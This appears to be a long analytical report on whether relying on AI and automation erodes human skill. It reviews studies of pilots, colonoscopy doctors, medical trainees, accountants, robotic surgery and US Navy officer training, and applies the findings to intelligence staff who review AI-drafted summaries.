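Casner and colleagues suggest that navigation skill fades when pilots habitually program the route and then think about something else. Pilots who follow the computer's work, predicting each turn and checking it against the chart, are still practising. If so, a major who only skims an AI draft would lose their skill, but would keep most of it by reading the raw reports alongside the draft.

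But the researchers measured the pilots' thoughts on the day of the test, not over the preceding years. Distraction that day may have caused more errors even in pilots who had lost no skill. Sixteen pilots are also too few to give a precise correlation.

Even if the explanation is right, telling people to stay engaged may not help much. Casner and colleagues question whether better monitoring is possible at all, given how hard it is to pay attention to a system that seldom fails. Giving people a task is more promising. When the computer calculates where to begin the descent, for instance, airline procedure has the crew make their own rough calculation. Similarly, a reviewer could mark on a map where each enemy unit ought to be before reading where the draft puts it.

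### Recent practice and long experience

The finding that hand flying survives well needs some qualification. In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had four equal groups of pilots fly a landing approach by hand. The groups were short-haul first officers, short-haul captains, long-haul first officers and long-haul captains. Long-haul pilots, who get fewer chances to practise, strayed further from the correct path. Recent practice predicted performance better than total flying experience or the time since flight school. *Stirring the Pot*, a related study of how pilots move the controls, used the same four groups for 126 randomly chosen pilots from a European airline.

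Ebbatson and colleagues (2010) also found that airline pilots' hand flying depended on how much of it they had done recently. Casner and colleagues cite that work and call what they observed in their own study "rustiness". The studies are compatible because Casner's team counted only errors large enough to matter in operation, while Haslbeck and Hoermann measured how far pilots deviated from the ideal path.

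Pilots may not realise that their manual flying skills have declined. The DOT Office of Inspector General describes a 2010 study by Michael Gillen of 30 experienced US airline pilots. 80% of them said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet, but their average scores for basic manoeuvres ranged from 2.4 to 3.2 on a five-point scale where the FAA's standard was 4. If this carries over to staff work, years of service and self-assessment would both be poor guides to who can still review drafts well.

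### Preparing and checking a flight plan

Planning a flight resembles staff work more closely than flying does, because the planner combines distances, winds and fuel use from several sources into a document that other people rely on. In *Cognitive skill degradation*, Volz (2018) investigated how automation affects flight-planning skill. Volz did the research with Michael Dorneich, and they published it as an article in 2020.

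The researchers began by interviewing six experienced pilots, who thought it vital to learn the calculations by hand before using software. The pilots accepted that software would do the sums in practice, but they believed that doing them by hand teaches beginners to estimate an answer and to notice when a result looks wrong. The traditional argument for having lieutenants write summaries is the same, and both rest on experts' opinions about how they learned.

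The students in the experiment had no experience of flight planning. They learned to calculate headings, speeds, distances and fuel with a circular slide rule, and trained until they got every question on a practice test right. They then did five sets of problems, two weeks apart. Everyone did the first and last sets by hand, but the groups differed in how they did the three in between. Of the 59 students who started, 46 finished.

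| Method for the three sets in between | Students | First score | Last score |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 18 | 70% | 50% |
| Alternating between app and hand | 12 | 83% | 47% |
| With an app | 16 | 77% | 37% |

The students who used only the app lost 40 percentage points, twice as many as those who worked by hand throughout. The difference was only just statistically significant, and part of it may be due to the app group's higher starting score, which left more room for a drop. The app group also found the last set more mentally demanding than the first.

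The experiment also had no group that went eight weeks without practice, so we can't tell whether working with the app preserved any skill. And the students had to produce correct answers rather than find errors in someone else's plan.

*Cognitive Skill Degradation* (Lubold, Finseth and colleagues, 2024), an FAA-funded study, tested 24 airline pilots. Eight were flying regularly, eight had been away from flying for 6 to 12 months, and eight had been away for 12 to 24 months. Their first task was to check a flight release, a software-written plan that sets out the route, fuel, weather and known defects.

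Most of the pilots checked the fuel with a rule of thumb, such as 6,000 pounds an hour for an Airbus A320. Several admitted they hadn't looked at the fuel figures, and they tended to say they trusted the airline's dispatchers. Two of the pilots who had been away longest could no longer fully remember their usual rule. Eleven pilots from the two groups that had stopped flying took part again five months later, and two of them had forgotten exact fuel and weight figures they had known the first time.

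Time away also seemed to change how pilots checked the route loaded in the computer. In the simulator, those with more recent experience tended to check it alone before checking it again with their copilot. Six of the eight who had been away longest did only the joint check. One pilot in that group said they "had the comfort and confidence but not the performance".

Other lapses were unrelated to time away. Some pilots skipped a long list of notices about hazards and closures, and current pilots were about as likely to skip them as the others. Half of all pilots programmed a holding pattern (a loop flown while waiting) incorrectly, again with no difference between the groups. Skipping the notices looks more like habit than lost knowledge, and an expert reviewer who approves drafts without opening the sources probably has a similar habit.

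Lubold and colleagues studied time away from flying rather than time spent with automation, and their groups were small. They didn't plant errors in the release, so their results describe how pilots check a document but not how many mistakes they would catch.

### How regulators responded

US aviation rules have long reflected the difference between manual and cognitive skills. As Casner and colleagues explain, pilots can go almost two years without flying and still fly alone in good visibility, but only six months if they want to fly by instruments, which demands more thought.

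Automation created another problem, because pilots could fly constantly but seldom by hand. In January 2013 the FAA urged airlines to give pilots more chances to fly manually, and that November it published a rule requiring more manual flying in simulator training by 2019. Before that deadline, the DOT Office of Inspector General visited nine randomly selected airlines to check their progress. Two discouraged manual flying in normal conditions, and only two analysed data on how much their pilots used the autopilot.

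The auditors were just as concerned about monitoring, the part of a pilot's job that most resembles review. Only 5 of the 19 simulator training plans they read specifically mentioned it. FAA inspectors said they didn't know how to assess it, apart from listening for the remarks that pilots are supposed to make aloud. The auditors recommended metrics that airlines could use to train and evaluate monitoring. The FAA agreed to define pilots' monitoring duties but rejected metrics as the basis for training.

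The current guidance is the FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), which the FAA still listed as active in October 2025. It is advisory, but it lists the manoeuvres that the rules require pilots to fly by hand in training, including a full departure and arrival and a flight with unreliable airspeed readings. The FAA wants pilots to develop manual and cognitive skills from the start of training, practise them throughout their careers and be evaluated regularly. It also recommends unexpected scenarios, because pilots know the standard exercises so well that their performance in them may not reflect their true skill.

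### What carries over to staff work

Only the cognitive results are relevant to reviewers, since checking a summary takes no hand-eye skill. A reviewer has to remember where the enemy's units are, compare each claim with those positions, and look for a second source when something doesn't fit. The pilots had the most trouble with these kinds of task, though a reviewer has more time than a pilot to look things up.

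Nearly all of this evidence concerns deskilling, the loss of skills people once had. The pilots studied by Casner and colleagues had learned to fly and navigate by hand before they relied on computers, and the researchers warn that their findings might not hold if airlines cut back that early training. The results therefore apply much less to a lieutenant who never wrote summaries than to a major who has stopped writing them. Volz's students are closer to the lieutenant, though even they mastered the task by hand before using the app. Evidence on never-skilling has to come from places where beginners missed the early practice, and the US Navy's ship-handling training may be one.

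Aviation also protects skills in ways that most staffs don't. Pilots practise emergencies in simulators, take regular tests and usually find out quickly when they have made a serious mistake. After an Asiana Airlines crew let their aircraft get too slow and crashed short of the runway at San Francisco in 2013, investigators established what the pilots had misunderstood about the automation. A military staff may not get such clear feedback. If a commander moves guns to meet an attack that exists only in an AI draft, and no attack comes, the staff may conclude that the guns deterred it and miss the draft's error.

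Regular testing is the easiest of these protections to copy. Twice a year, everyone who signs intelligence summaries could write one from raw reports without AI, then review a draft containing planted fabrications. Pilots' experience suggests that the kinds of fabrication should change each time, or people will learn what to expect, and that examiners need to make sure nobody uses AI. One examiner told the DOT Office of Inspector General that most pilots switch on the autopilot as soon as they can during evaluations.

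Tests alone won't maintain the skill. The pilots in Casner's and Gillen's studies worked for airlines, which have to test their pilots regularly, and many still performed poorly. They needed practice between tests, but nobody knows how much would be enough. The FAA advises airlines against setting quotas for manual flying without scientific evidence, and a rule of one unaided summary a week would be such a quota. In Volz's experiment, the students who alternated between methods worked by hand every four weeks and still lost 36 percentage points. Those who worked by hand every two weeks stopped declining after the second set but didn't improve, perhaps because nobody told them which answers were wrong. A lieutenant would probably learn little from writing a weekly summary unless someone senior corrected it.

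## Clinical studies of doctors before, during and after AI use

Nobody had tested the airline pilots before they came to rely on automation, so their lapses could have had other causes. Colonoscopy clinics routinely record what each doctor finds, and researchers have used these records to compare doctors' unaided work before and after they began using AI. Researchers have also compared doctors trained with and without AI. Of the three main studies, one appears to show a loss of skill, one no change and one a gain.

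### How AI helps doctors find polyps

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. The doctor pushes the tube to the far end of the bowel, then inspects the lining while slowly pulling the tube out. The doctor looks for polyps (small growths) and removes any that could become cancerous, especially the type called adenomas.

Computer-aided detection software analyses the live video and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp. It can mark only what the camera shows. The doctor still has to steer the tube, look behind the folds and decide whether a box contains a polyp.

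The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the percentage of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Nobody knows how many adenomas a patient has, so the rate can't show what the doctor missed in a particular case. But if two doctors each examine hundreds of similar patients, the one with the lower rate is probably missing more.

*Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of more than 30,000 people in which computer-aided detection raised the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies that find at least one precancerous polyp, from 36.7% to 44.7%. Results from routine practice are less impressive. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, describes a three-month trial at Stanford in which doctors had a rate of 40.1% with the software and 41.8% without it, and the clinic stopped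 using it. These figures measure detection with the AI's help, but they don't show whether using it changes doctors' skill.

### Experienced doctors in Poland

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI in late 2021. As part of a trial, the clinics used the AI on some days and not on others. The study compared unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the AI was introduced with unaided colonoscopies from the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years of experience.

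The doctors' unaided adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of about a fifth. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, was a fall of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma (the chance of finding one divided by the chance of not finding one) were 31% lower than before, an odds ratio of 0.69.

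Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to the AI become less focused and less motivated without it. They cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved around the screen less when the software was running. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, propose a more benign explanation. Doctors with a reliable detector may practise watching for polyps less and put the effort into other parts of the job, such as exposing more of the bowel lining. Three months is a short time to lose knowledge built up over 28 years, so the fall, if it was real, probably had more to do with attention than with lost knowledge.

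The fall may also have had nothing to do with AI. The study had no comparison group of clinics that carried on without AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused it. Zhou is mainly concerned that the patients differed. The later group included more men and more sedated patients, which should have raised the detection rate, but it was also slightly younger, which should have lowered it. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but other differences may remain.

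The clinics also got much busier. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the three months after the AI arrived, up from 795 in the three months before. Busy doctors may withdraw the tube faster and see less, but the researchers had no withdrawal times to check whether these doctors sped up.

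The examinations done with AI also give some reason for doubt. In the same three months, doctors using the software had a detection rate of 25.3%, below their earlier unaided rate of 28.4%. If they had lost only their ability to work without help, their rate with help should have been at least as high as that earlier rate. A change in the patients or the pace of work would explain why detection was low both with and without AI. However, the gap between 25.3% and 28.4% could be due to chance.

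*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) summarises another objection, that other measures did not significantly decline. This weakens the finding less than it might seem to, because the average number of adenomas found per colonoscopy also fell by about a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43, and the drop narrowly missed statistical significance. But the number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, stayed the same.

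Rates fell most at the clinics where they had been highest before AI. At one, the rate fell 12 points from 39.7%. Some of this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones. That might explain why some clinics fell further than others, but not why the average across all four fell, since the researchers didn't choose the clinics for their high rates.

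In a reply to van de Sande and other critics, Budzyń and two co-authors called the study hypothesis-generating and asked for proper trials. That seems right, since the study is a good reason to check whether experienced people get worse at unaided work, but weak evidence that they do.

### Before, during and after AI in Norway

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 doctors who performed 5,013 colonoscopies. Mori was also an author of the Polish study. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again, and aimed to do at least 100 colonoscopies in each phase. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp that looked at least 5 millimetres wide. This measure is easier to record than the adenoma detection rate because no laboratory has to examine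 the polyp, but it depends on the doctor's estimate of size.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found significantly more polyps with the AI, while the experienced ones did not. After the AI was removed, the inexperienced doctors still seemed to find more polyps than they had before using it. But they were now seeing older patients, who have more polyps, and fewer patients with inflammatory bowel disease, in whom doctors found fewer polyps. After the researchers adjusted for such differences, the odds ratio was 1.03, or practically no change.

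The confidence interval for that odds ratio ran from 0.79 to 1.34. For a doctor who starts at 31.9%, that is equivalent to ending between about 27% and about 39%. The study therefore found no sign of a lasting loss among inexperienced doctors, but its data are still compatible with a loss of almost five percentage points.

Most of the evidence from the last phase also comes from only four of the seven inexperienced doctors. The other three did 17, 25 and 14 colonoscopies. They found polyps in 10 of these 56 examinations, too small a sample to tell whether they had got better or worse.

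The "inexperienced" doctors in this study had each done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies and had learned the basics before the study gave them AI. A lieutenant with comparable experience would have written at least a hundred summaries. The study therefore doesn't test never-skilling, in which people fail to learn a skill because they rely on AI from the start.

It also lacked a comparison group of inexperienced doctors who never used AI. For the inexperienced doctors in the study, the first and last phases were about 17 months apart on average. If doctors normally improve over that time, a flat result could mean that the AI kept them from improving. But they may have had little left to learn. Pedersen and colleagues cite a study in which trainees' detection rates stopped rising after their first 300 colonoscopies.

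The Norwegian and Polish results conflict less than they appear to. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may be temporary and disappear once the AI is removed. Chance could also explain much of the disagreement. The odds ratio for the experienced Norwegians was 0.93 (interval 0.76 to 1.12), and the Polish interval was 0.53 to 0.89, so a modest loss would fit both studies.

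The Polish arrangement is more realistic for staffs. An intelligence section that uses AI every day and suddenly loses its network has to write that evening's summary unaided, without months to readjust.

A longer study by Okumura and colleagues, also described by Pedersen and colleagues, is more encouraging. Doctors' unaided detection rates did not decline over three years of access to the software. Doctors who started with high rates improved faster, while those with low rates showed no significant change. An editorial on the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this a reassuring signal. Pedersen and colleagues are more cautious, because doctors can learn a lot from ordinary experience in three years. The difference between doctors with high and low rates resembles the result of the trial with patent lawyers, where only the seniors gained on average.

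### Doctors who trained with AI

*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) came closest to testing never-skilling. This retrospective study compared six doctors who had learned colonoscopy at one Polish centre, three with computer-aided detection and three without. Every trainee had to do at least 500 supervised colonoscopies. The researchers then examined each doctor's first 1,000 colonoscopies after training, all done without AI.

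The doctors who had trained with AI had an adenoma detection rate of 35.5%, compared with 30.3% for the others. Their detection rate for sessile lesions, which are flatter and harder to see, was also higher, at 12.5% compared with 7.1%. These results suggest that learning with AI had not left them unable to spot polyps for themselves.

Orzeszko and colleagues think the software's false alarms may have helped. Trainees had to examine every box and decide whether it contained a polyp, which could have taught them to inspect the bowel thoroughly. The AI-trained doctors took longer to withdraw the tube, 9 minutes instead of 8, although 38% of these times were missing. They may have found more because they looked for longer, rather than because they were better at recognising what they saw. This hardly matters for patients. In a military or intelligence staff, it would mean that trainees had learned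 patience from the AI, which would help them check forty reports but not understand how rocket battalions behave.

The result is less precise than a sample of 6,000 patients would suggest, because only six people received the training. A thousand examinations give a good estimate of one doctor's detection rate, but they don't show whether that doctor would have been just as good after ordinary training.

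Doctors differ a lot even without AI. In the Norwegian study, the seven inexperienced doctors' rates ranged from 22% to 46% before they used it. Suppose that the rates of doctors with identical training have a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, which is probably conservative given that range. The difference between the averages of two groups of three then has a standard error of:

6 × √(1/3 + 1/3) ≈ 4.9 percentage points

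With a standard error that large, a gap of 5 points or more in either direction would appear about three times in ten even if the AI made no difference. The study's own confidence interval, 2.9 to 7.6 points, is much narrower because it was calculated using patients as the sample.

The doctors also had different mentors and were not randomly assigned to the two groups, so one excellent teacher could have produced the whole difference. The study is some evidence that training with AI doesn't always prevent people from learning a skill, but it can't show that such training is better.

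Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov expect the opposite effect. In the same correspondence as van de Sande's letter, they warn that trainees may wait for the AI's box to appear instead of learning to search systematically, and they recommend regular sessions with the AI switched off. Orzeszko's study reports no such sessions, and its trainees still did well, but three people are too few to dismiss the concern.

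### Other trainees tested without AI

Experiments in other specialties have randomly assigned more trainees, though for much shorter periods. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted training for proximal caries diagnosis by undergraduate dental students* (Alkattan, Alreshaid and colleagues, 2026), students had a one-hour lesson on finding tooth decay in X-rays. Half saw each X-ray both with and without coloured AI markings, while the rest saw only the ordinary X-ray. A day later, 79 students took a test without AI. The AI group averaged 27.7 out of 60 and the others 27.4.

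This equal result is hard to interpret because neither group improved on its score from before the lesson, so the comparison can't show whether AI helps or hinders learning. Alkattan and colleagues also report that the AI group finished the final test faster. But that group was also faster on the first test, and its time fell by only about 20 seconds more than the other group's.

Trainees who got more practice showed clearer gains. In *Artificial Intelligence for Detecting Fetal Orofacial Clefts and Advancing Medical Education*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 24 trainees and junior radiologists to two ways of learning to recognise cleft lips and palates in fetal ultrasound scans. Once a week for four weeks, they studied 20 cases and then took a 300-case exam. The AI group, whose training cases came with boxes around the important structures and a suggested diagnosis,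 learned faster. The AI was part of the training, so the exams presumably measured unaided skill.

The review *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education* describes two experiments in which medical students trained with AI on X-rays. Students who trained on 100 hip X-rays became significantly better at finding fractures, particularly if they had started with low scores. Students who trained on 15 chest X-rays did no better than a control group. The chest X-ray software was also less accurate, so the amount of practice may not fully explain the different results.

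Another review, *Artificial intelligence in radiology education*, reports an experiment in which 12 radiology residents learned to assess breast ultrasound scans. After training, those who had learned with computer-aided diagnosis averaged 52 points, those taught in person by an expert averaged 54, and those who had studied alone averaged 38. The groups were too small for the exact scores to mean much, but the ranking suggests that AI can do part of a teacher's job when no teacher is available, as is often the case for a lieutenant on a night shift.

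In all these experiments the AI showed learners where to look and what the answer was, much like the worked examples that help beginners in algebra. None of the experiments followed trainees through years of work in which AI handled the routine cases. *Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist* (2026) says it is still unknown whether never-skilling, deskilling or mis-skilling occurs over a full specialty training, and points out that radiologists have traditionally built their judgement by reading large numbers of routine scans.

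Diagnostic reasoning is more like writing a staff estimate than finding polyps is, but there is even less evidence about it. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 students, those using ChatGPT named the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those using only traditional resources. These figures measure performance while using ChatGPT, and in the experiment with Turkish school pupils, performance with AI was a poor guide to learning.

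*Upskilling or deskilling?* (Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which eight radiology residents rated the severity of COVID-19 in chest X-rays with and without AI. The residents made smaller errors with AI and resisted its larger mistakes. The researchers call this resistance resilience to deskilling. But they didn't test the residents without AI afterwards, so despite the paper's title, the experiment doesn't show whether anyone gained or lost skill.

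### When AI fills in the report

One experiment used something much more like an AI draft. Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze*, had eight residents and medical students report on 35 chest X-rays in three ways: in their own words, on an empty form, and on a form that AI had already filled in, where they could change any entry. The researchers measured accuracy as agreement with a panel of six experts, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

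| Type of report | Average time per X-ray | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Own words | 88 seconds | 0.58 |
| Empty form | 37 seconds | 0.60 |
| Form filled in by AI | 25 seconds | 0.71 |

The completed form made people faster and more accurate, and novices gained the most. But most of the time saved came from using a form at all, so a staff that wants faster summaries could try a better template before trying AI.

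The AI's entries scored 0.81, higher than the reports readers produced by correcting them, so on average the readers would have done better to change nothing. They evidently didn't approve the forms blindly, but they lacked the sensitivity, in signal detection terms, to tell reliably which entries needed changing. Some of the changes may have been reasonable differences of opinion, since the line between a mild and a moderate finding is partly a matter of judgement.

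Readers' eye movements did not differ significantly between the completed form and the empty one, so eye tracking gave no clear sign that the AI's entries made people look less carefully. With eight readers, the experiment could easily have missed a difference. It also didn't test people who learn radiology from completed forms. Staffs would learn the most about their own lieutenants from a clinical study that did.

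Doctors can also gain little from a good AI when it gives them a whole conclusion. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 doctors worked through difficult written cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% for their reasoning, doctors without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors may have asked it poor questions or rejected correct answers that contradicted their first impressions, but the trial didn't test these explanations.

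### From marked polyps to written summaries

The colonoscopy studies can't directly show how AI drafting affects staff, because the colonoscopy software does much less of the work. A doctor using it still has to examine the whole bowel, even if the software never flags anything. The equivalent tool for an intelligence section would highlight passages in the raw reports that might be important. The lieutenant would still read the reports, choose what to include and write the summary, whereas an AI drafting tool does all of this before the lieutenant starts.

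If people learn by doing these tasks themselves, AI drafting should harm their learning more than computer-aided detection does. Trainees in Orzeszko's study did at least 500 colonoscopies themselves, whereas a lieutenant could sign 500 AI drafts without writing any summaries. The lack of a clear loss in Norway and the apparent gain among the three AI-trained doctors are therefore only weak reassurance for staffs.

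Margondai and colleagues make a similar argument about technology in general. Older tools stored information or did calculations but left people to compose their own thoughts, whereas generative AI also does the composing. The older tools often did no harm; for example, two meta-analyses, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, found that calculators improved students' skills. Margondai and colleagues accept that there is little evidence yet on whether generative AI will have a different effect.

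The tools also differ in how easily doctors can check them. Sánchez suggests that AI helps doctors most when it points to something they can quickly inspect. A doctor can look inside a box on the screen and decide in seconds, while checking a fluent diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. This is a hypothesis, but it fits the contrast between the colonoscopy trials and the GPT-4 trial.

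An intelligence summary contains both kinds of claim. The claim that the rocket battalion moved to Kell Farm, which cites a report, is like a box on the screen. The forecast of an attack within 48 hours is more like a diagnosis. Having lieutenants write first and then ask the AI for contradicting reports is therefore probably most useful for forecasts.

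## Organisations in which juniors stopped doing the work

Most of the experiments described so far lasted hours or weeks, and the longest study of doctors lasted three years, but a lieutenant may take fifteen years to become the head of a division's intelligence section. The third claim behind the worry about AI drafting is that a gap in knowledge lasts until novices become reviewers. The best test of this claim is an organisation that changed how its juniors learned and kept the change for years. Researchers and auditors have described a few, including an accounting firm, some teaching hospitals and the US Navy.

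### Accountants with a reliable program

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) is a study of a northern European firm with nearly 1,000 employees that handled depreciation for other companies. Depreciation means spreading the cost of long-lasting assets, such as buildings and machinery, over many years. In the firm's country, the depreciation rules for company accounts differ so much from the tax rules that accountants have to track two sets of figures.

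In 2008 the firm bought a program that calculated depreciation, kept up with changes in tax law and produced a finished tax report. The accountants entered the prices of the assets and chose the depreciation methods. They were still legally responsible for the reports, but began submitting them without examining them. When the tax agency had a question, one accountant pasted in the reply that the program suggested. The program could show how it had processed the figures, but the accountants rarely looked.

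In 2015 managers replaced the program with a general accounting system that had no such function, to simplify the firm's software. The accountants had to do the work in spreadsheets and found they had forgotten how. Some months later, the tax agency and the firm's clients began asking why balance sheets didn't match. Nobody had allocated the differences between the two sets of depreciation figures, which the old program had always done. One accountant said they hadn't even known it needed doing. The firm had to call in consultants from the old program's maker to correct the reports.

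The head of the unit was highly skilled at this kind of accounting and was still surprised to learn how little her staff knew. While the program worked, its reports were correct, so she had no reason to suspect a problem. An experienced intelligence chief who receives sound AI drafts from a lieutenant every day could be in the same position.

The firm's one precaution had been to make a single accountant responsible for attending outside courses and teaching the others. A colleague recalled often tuning out during these sessions because the program already handled whatever they covered. The accountant who taught them disliked the decision to drop the program and left soon afterwards, taking much of the remaining knowledge. A staff runs the same risk if it relies on one experienced member who can still write a summary without AI.

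Both deskilling and never-skilling seem to have happened at this firm. One accountant with long experience of fixed assets lost her confidence in doing the work by hand. Two others, who had joined at about the time the program arrived, could handle standard cases but not the finer points, which people mostly pick up through practice. As the third claim predicts, they still hadn't learned these seven years later, when they were responsible for numerous clients' records.

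Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain this with two vicious circles. In the first, people who rely on a program stop paying attention to the task and lose skill, which makes the task harder to do by hand and the program more attractive. In the second, managers see good results and stop insisting on training. The evidence for both comes from 25 interviews with 16 people, including some outside the firm. Nobody tested the accountants' skills before or after, and a study of one firm can't show how often this happens.

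The accountants recovered by studying the tax rules and the old program's manual, and by working backwards from its spreadsheets to find out what it had done. Managers made training compulsory this time. By mid-2017, about two years after the firm lost the program, the accountants' skills were clearly improving. The accounting manager still considers the software highly beneficial, according to Rinta-Kahila (2024). That view is reasonable, since the firm got seven years of correct reports and saved a great deal of time, although the recovery was painful.

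No one reported any mistakes by the program, however. The accountants were unable to take over its work, which is different from failing to catch its errors. A language model that fabricates things every week might keep its reviewers more alert than the accountants were. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues think the accountants stopped paying attention partly because the program was reliable, so military staff may become more likely to do the same as AI drafts improve.

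### Surgeons and bankers

Surgical trainees traditionally learn by helping with operations and doing more of each one as they improve. Matt Beane, who studies how people learn to work with new technology, investigated what happened when hospitals introduced surgical robots, which a surgeon controls from a console. He watched 94 operations at five hospitals and interviewed surgeons and trainees at 13 more, according to SurgRob's *Medical training in the robotics age leaves tomorrow's surgeons short on skills* (2022).

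Beane explains in Robohub's *Beyond safety* that the robot lets one surgeon do most of the operation alone, which makes trainees' help unnecessary. Beane told UC Santa Barbara that trainees got ten to twenty times less practice as a result. AI drafting could likewise reduce lieutenants' practice. A captain who can get a summary from a model in two minutes may not ask a lieutenant for one, and the lieutenant would then not even have an AI draft to correct.

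A minority of trainees became competent anyway. In *Shadow Learning* (2018), Beane reports that the approved way of learning worked well for traditional surgery but failed for robotic surgery. The successful trainees specialised in robotic surgery early and got less general training as a result. They also rehearsed away from the operating table and took on work near the limit of their ability with little supervision. Hospitals could easily have wrongly taken their success as evidence that the training worked.

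Beane's evidence has limits. The study relied on observation and interviews, and the *Beyond safety* article says the fieldwork covered a single make of robot and mainly urology. The study also concerns a manual skill, which a reviewer doesn't need. Still, it suggests that a few determined juniors can learn under almost any arrangement, as some of the junior patent lawyers seem to have done. A lieutenant can also do extra practice much more safely than a surgeon can, by writing a practice summary in the evening and comparing it with the one the section sent out.

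Groups that use the same kind of tool don't all check its output in the same way. In *When Knowledge Work and Analytical Technologies Collide*, Anthony (2021) spent two years observing four groups at the same investment bank that used software to analyse financial data. Anthony was interested in "black boxing", or trusting a tool without understanding how it works. The groups validated their analyses in two distinct ways. This suggests that a group's habits matter as well as its software, so two intelligence sections with the same AI tool could produce very different reviewers. Observation of this kind is better for learning how people check work than for counting the errors they miss.

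### New naval officers and a box of discs

Until 2003, the US Navy gave new ship's officers a course in ship handling, navigation and other basics before they joined their first ship. It then closed the course and sent ensigns, its most junior officers, straight to sea with the lessons on a set of compact discs. Officers called this "SWOS in a Box", after the Surface Warfare Officers School that had taught the course.

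The ensigns still stood watch on the bridge and learned to drive the ship under supervision, but they no longer got several months of teaching first. The case is therefore better evidence about losing instruction than about losing practice. It is still relevant to lieutenants who work from AI drafts, because much of their instruction used to come from seniors correcting their writing.

The change was a success by the measures the Navy kept, but the Navy had no measure of how well the officers did their jobs. The change saved about $50 million a year, according to *Navy Readiness* (2019), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Officers also qualified in about 16 months instead of 24, according to *An Assessment of the Effectiveness of Computer-based Training* (Bowman, Crawford and Mehay, 2009). In 2010, GAO recommended that the Navy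 develop a measure of job performance. The Navy agreed, but didn't do so for the discs or for the courses that followed them.

Bowman and colleagues at the Naval Postgraduate School interviewed 17 junior officers who had used the discs. Fourteen disliked them, and one admitted cheating to get through. Of the 15 who were asked about mentors, 12 had none. The researchers also interviewed six captains who had commanded ships. The captains said that when ensigns did get help, it often came from someone with little more experience, such as an officer on a second assignment. They also thought that these second-assignment officers knew less than they should about running a division, the team of sailors that a junior officer leads.

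These comments suggest how a skill gap could spread before anyone who has it becomes a senior officer. Ensigns who had learned poorly were teaching the next ensigns within two or three years. Likewise, a lieutenant in an intelligence section who has worked only from AI drafts may be teaching a newcomer to check them long before becoming a captain.

The study also contains some encouraging evidence that gaps in basic knowledge may be quick to close. Bowman and colleagues analysed the test scores of 733 officers who had used the discs and then gone to the school for three weeks of classes. When the officers arrived, their scores differed according to their type of ship, home port and education, but most or all of these differences disappeared after some classroom teaching. This shows only that the groups had become more alike, not that they knew as much as officers who had taken the old course.

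The Navy gradually brought the teaching back, as the history in the U.S. Navy's *Comprehensive Review of Recent Surface Force Incidents* (2017) shows.

| Year | Early training for a ship's officer |
|---|---|
| Before 2003 | 16 weeks of classes before joining a ship |
| 2003 | Discs on board, then 3 weeks of classes after about a year |
| 2008 | A 3-week introductory course added |
| 2012 | An 8-week course replaces both short courses |
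| 2014 | A further 4-week course added before the second assignment |
| 2016 | Courses extended to 9 and 5 weeks |

GAO gives slightly different details. For example, it says that the original course lasted six months and that the return to classroom teaching began in late 2010. Either way, the Navy had recognised by 2008 that the discs were inadequate, and it had restored much of the teaching before the accidents that drew public attention to its training.

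### The collisions of 2017

In June 2017 the destroyer USS Fitzgerald collided with a container ship off Japan, killing seven sailors. Two months later, the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker, killing ten. Two other Navy ships had accidents in the western Pacific that year.

The Navy's review found that crews in these accidents had failed at basic seamanship. They had radar, lookouts and other sources of information, but they didn't use them to understand the danger, or didn't act on what they learned. In all four accidents, the officers and sailors on watch had inadequate training in the rules for preventing collisions at sea. The Fitzgerald's officer of the deck, who is in charge of the bridge when the captain is absent, didn't call the captain when standing orders required it.

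But the review named many other causes. The Navy was giving too many missions to too few ships, which left crews based in Japan with less time to train. Tired sailors contributed to both fatal collisions. Headquarters didn't recognise how much risk was building up, partly because of a "can-do" culture in which people took shortcuts to complete their missions. All four ships had passed their navigation certifications, so the Navy's checks failed to detect that their crews weren't proficient.

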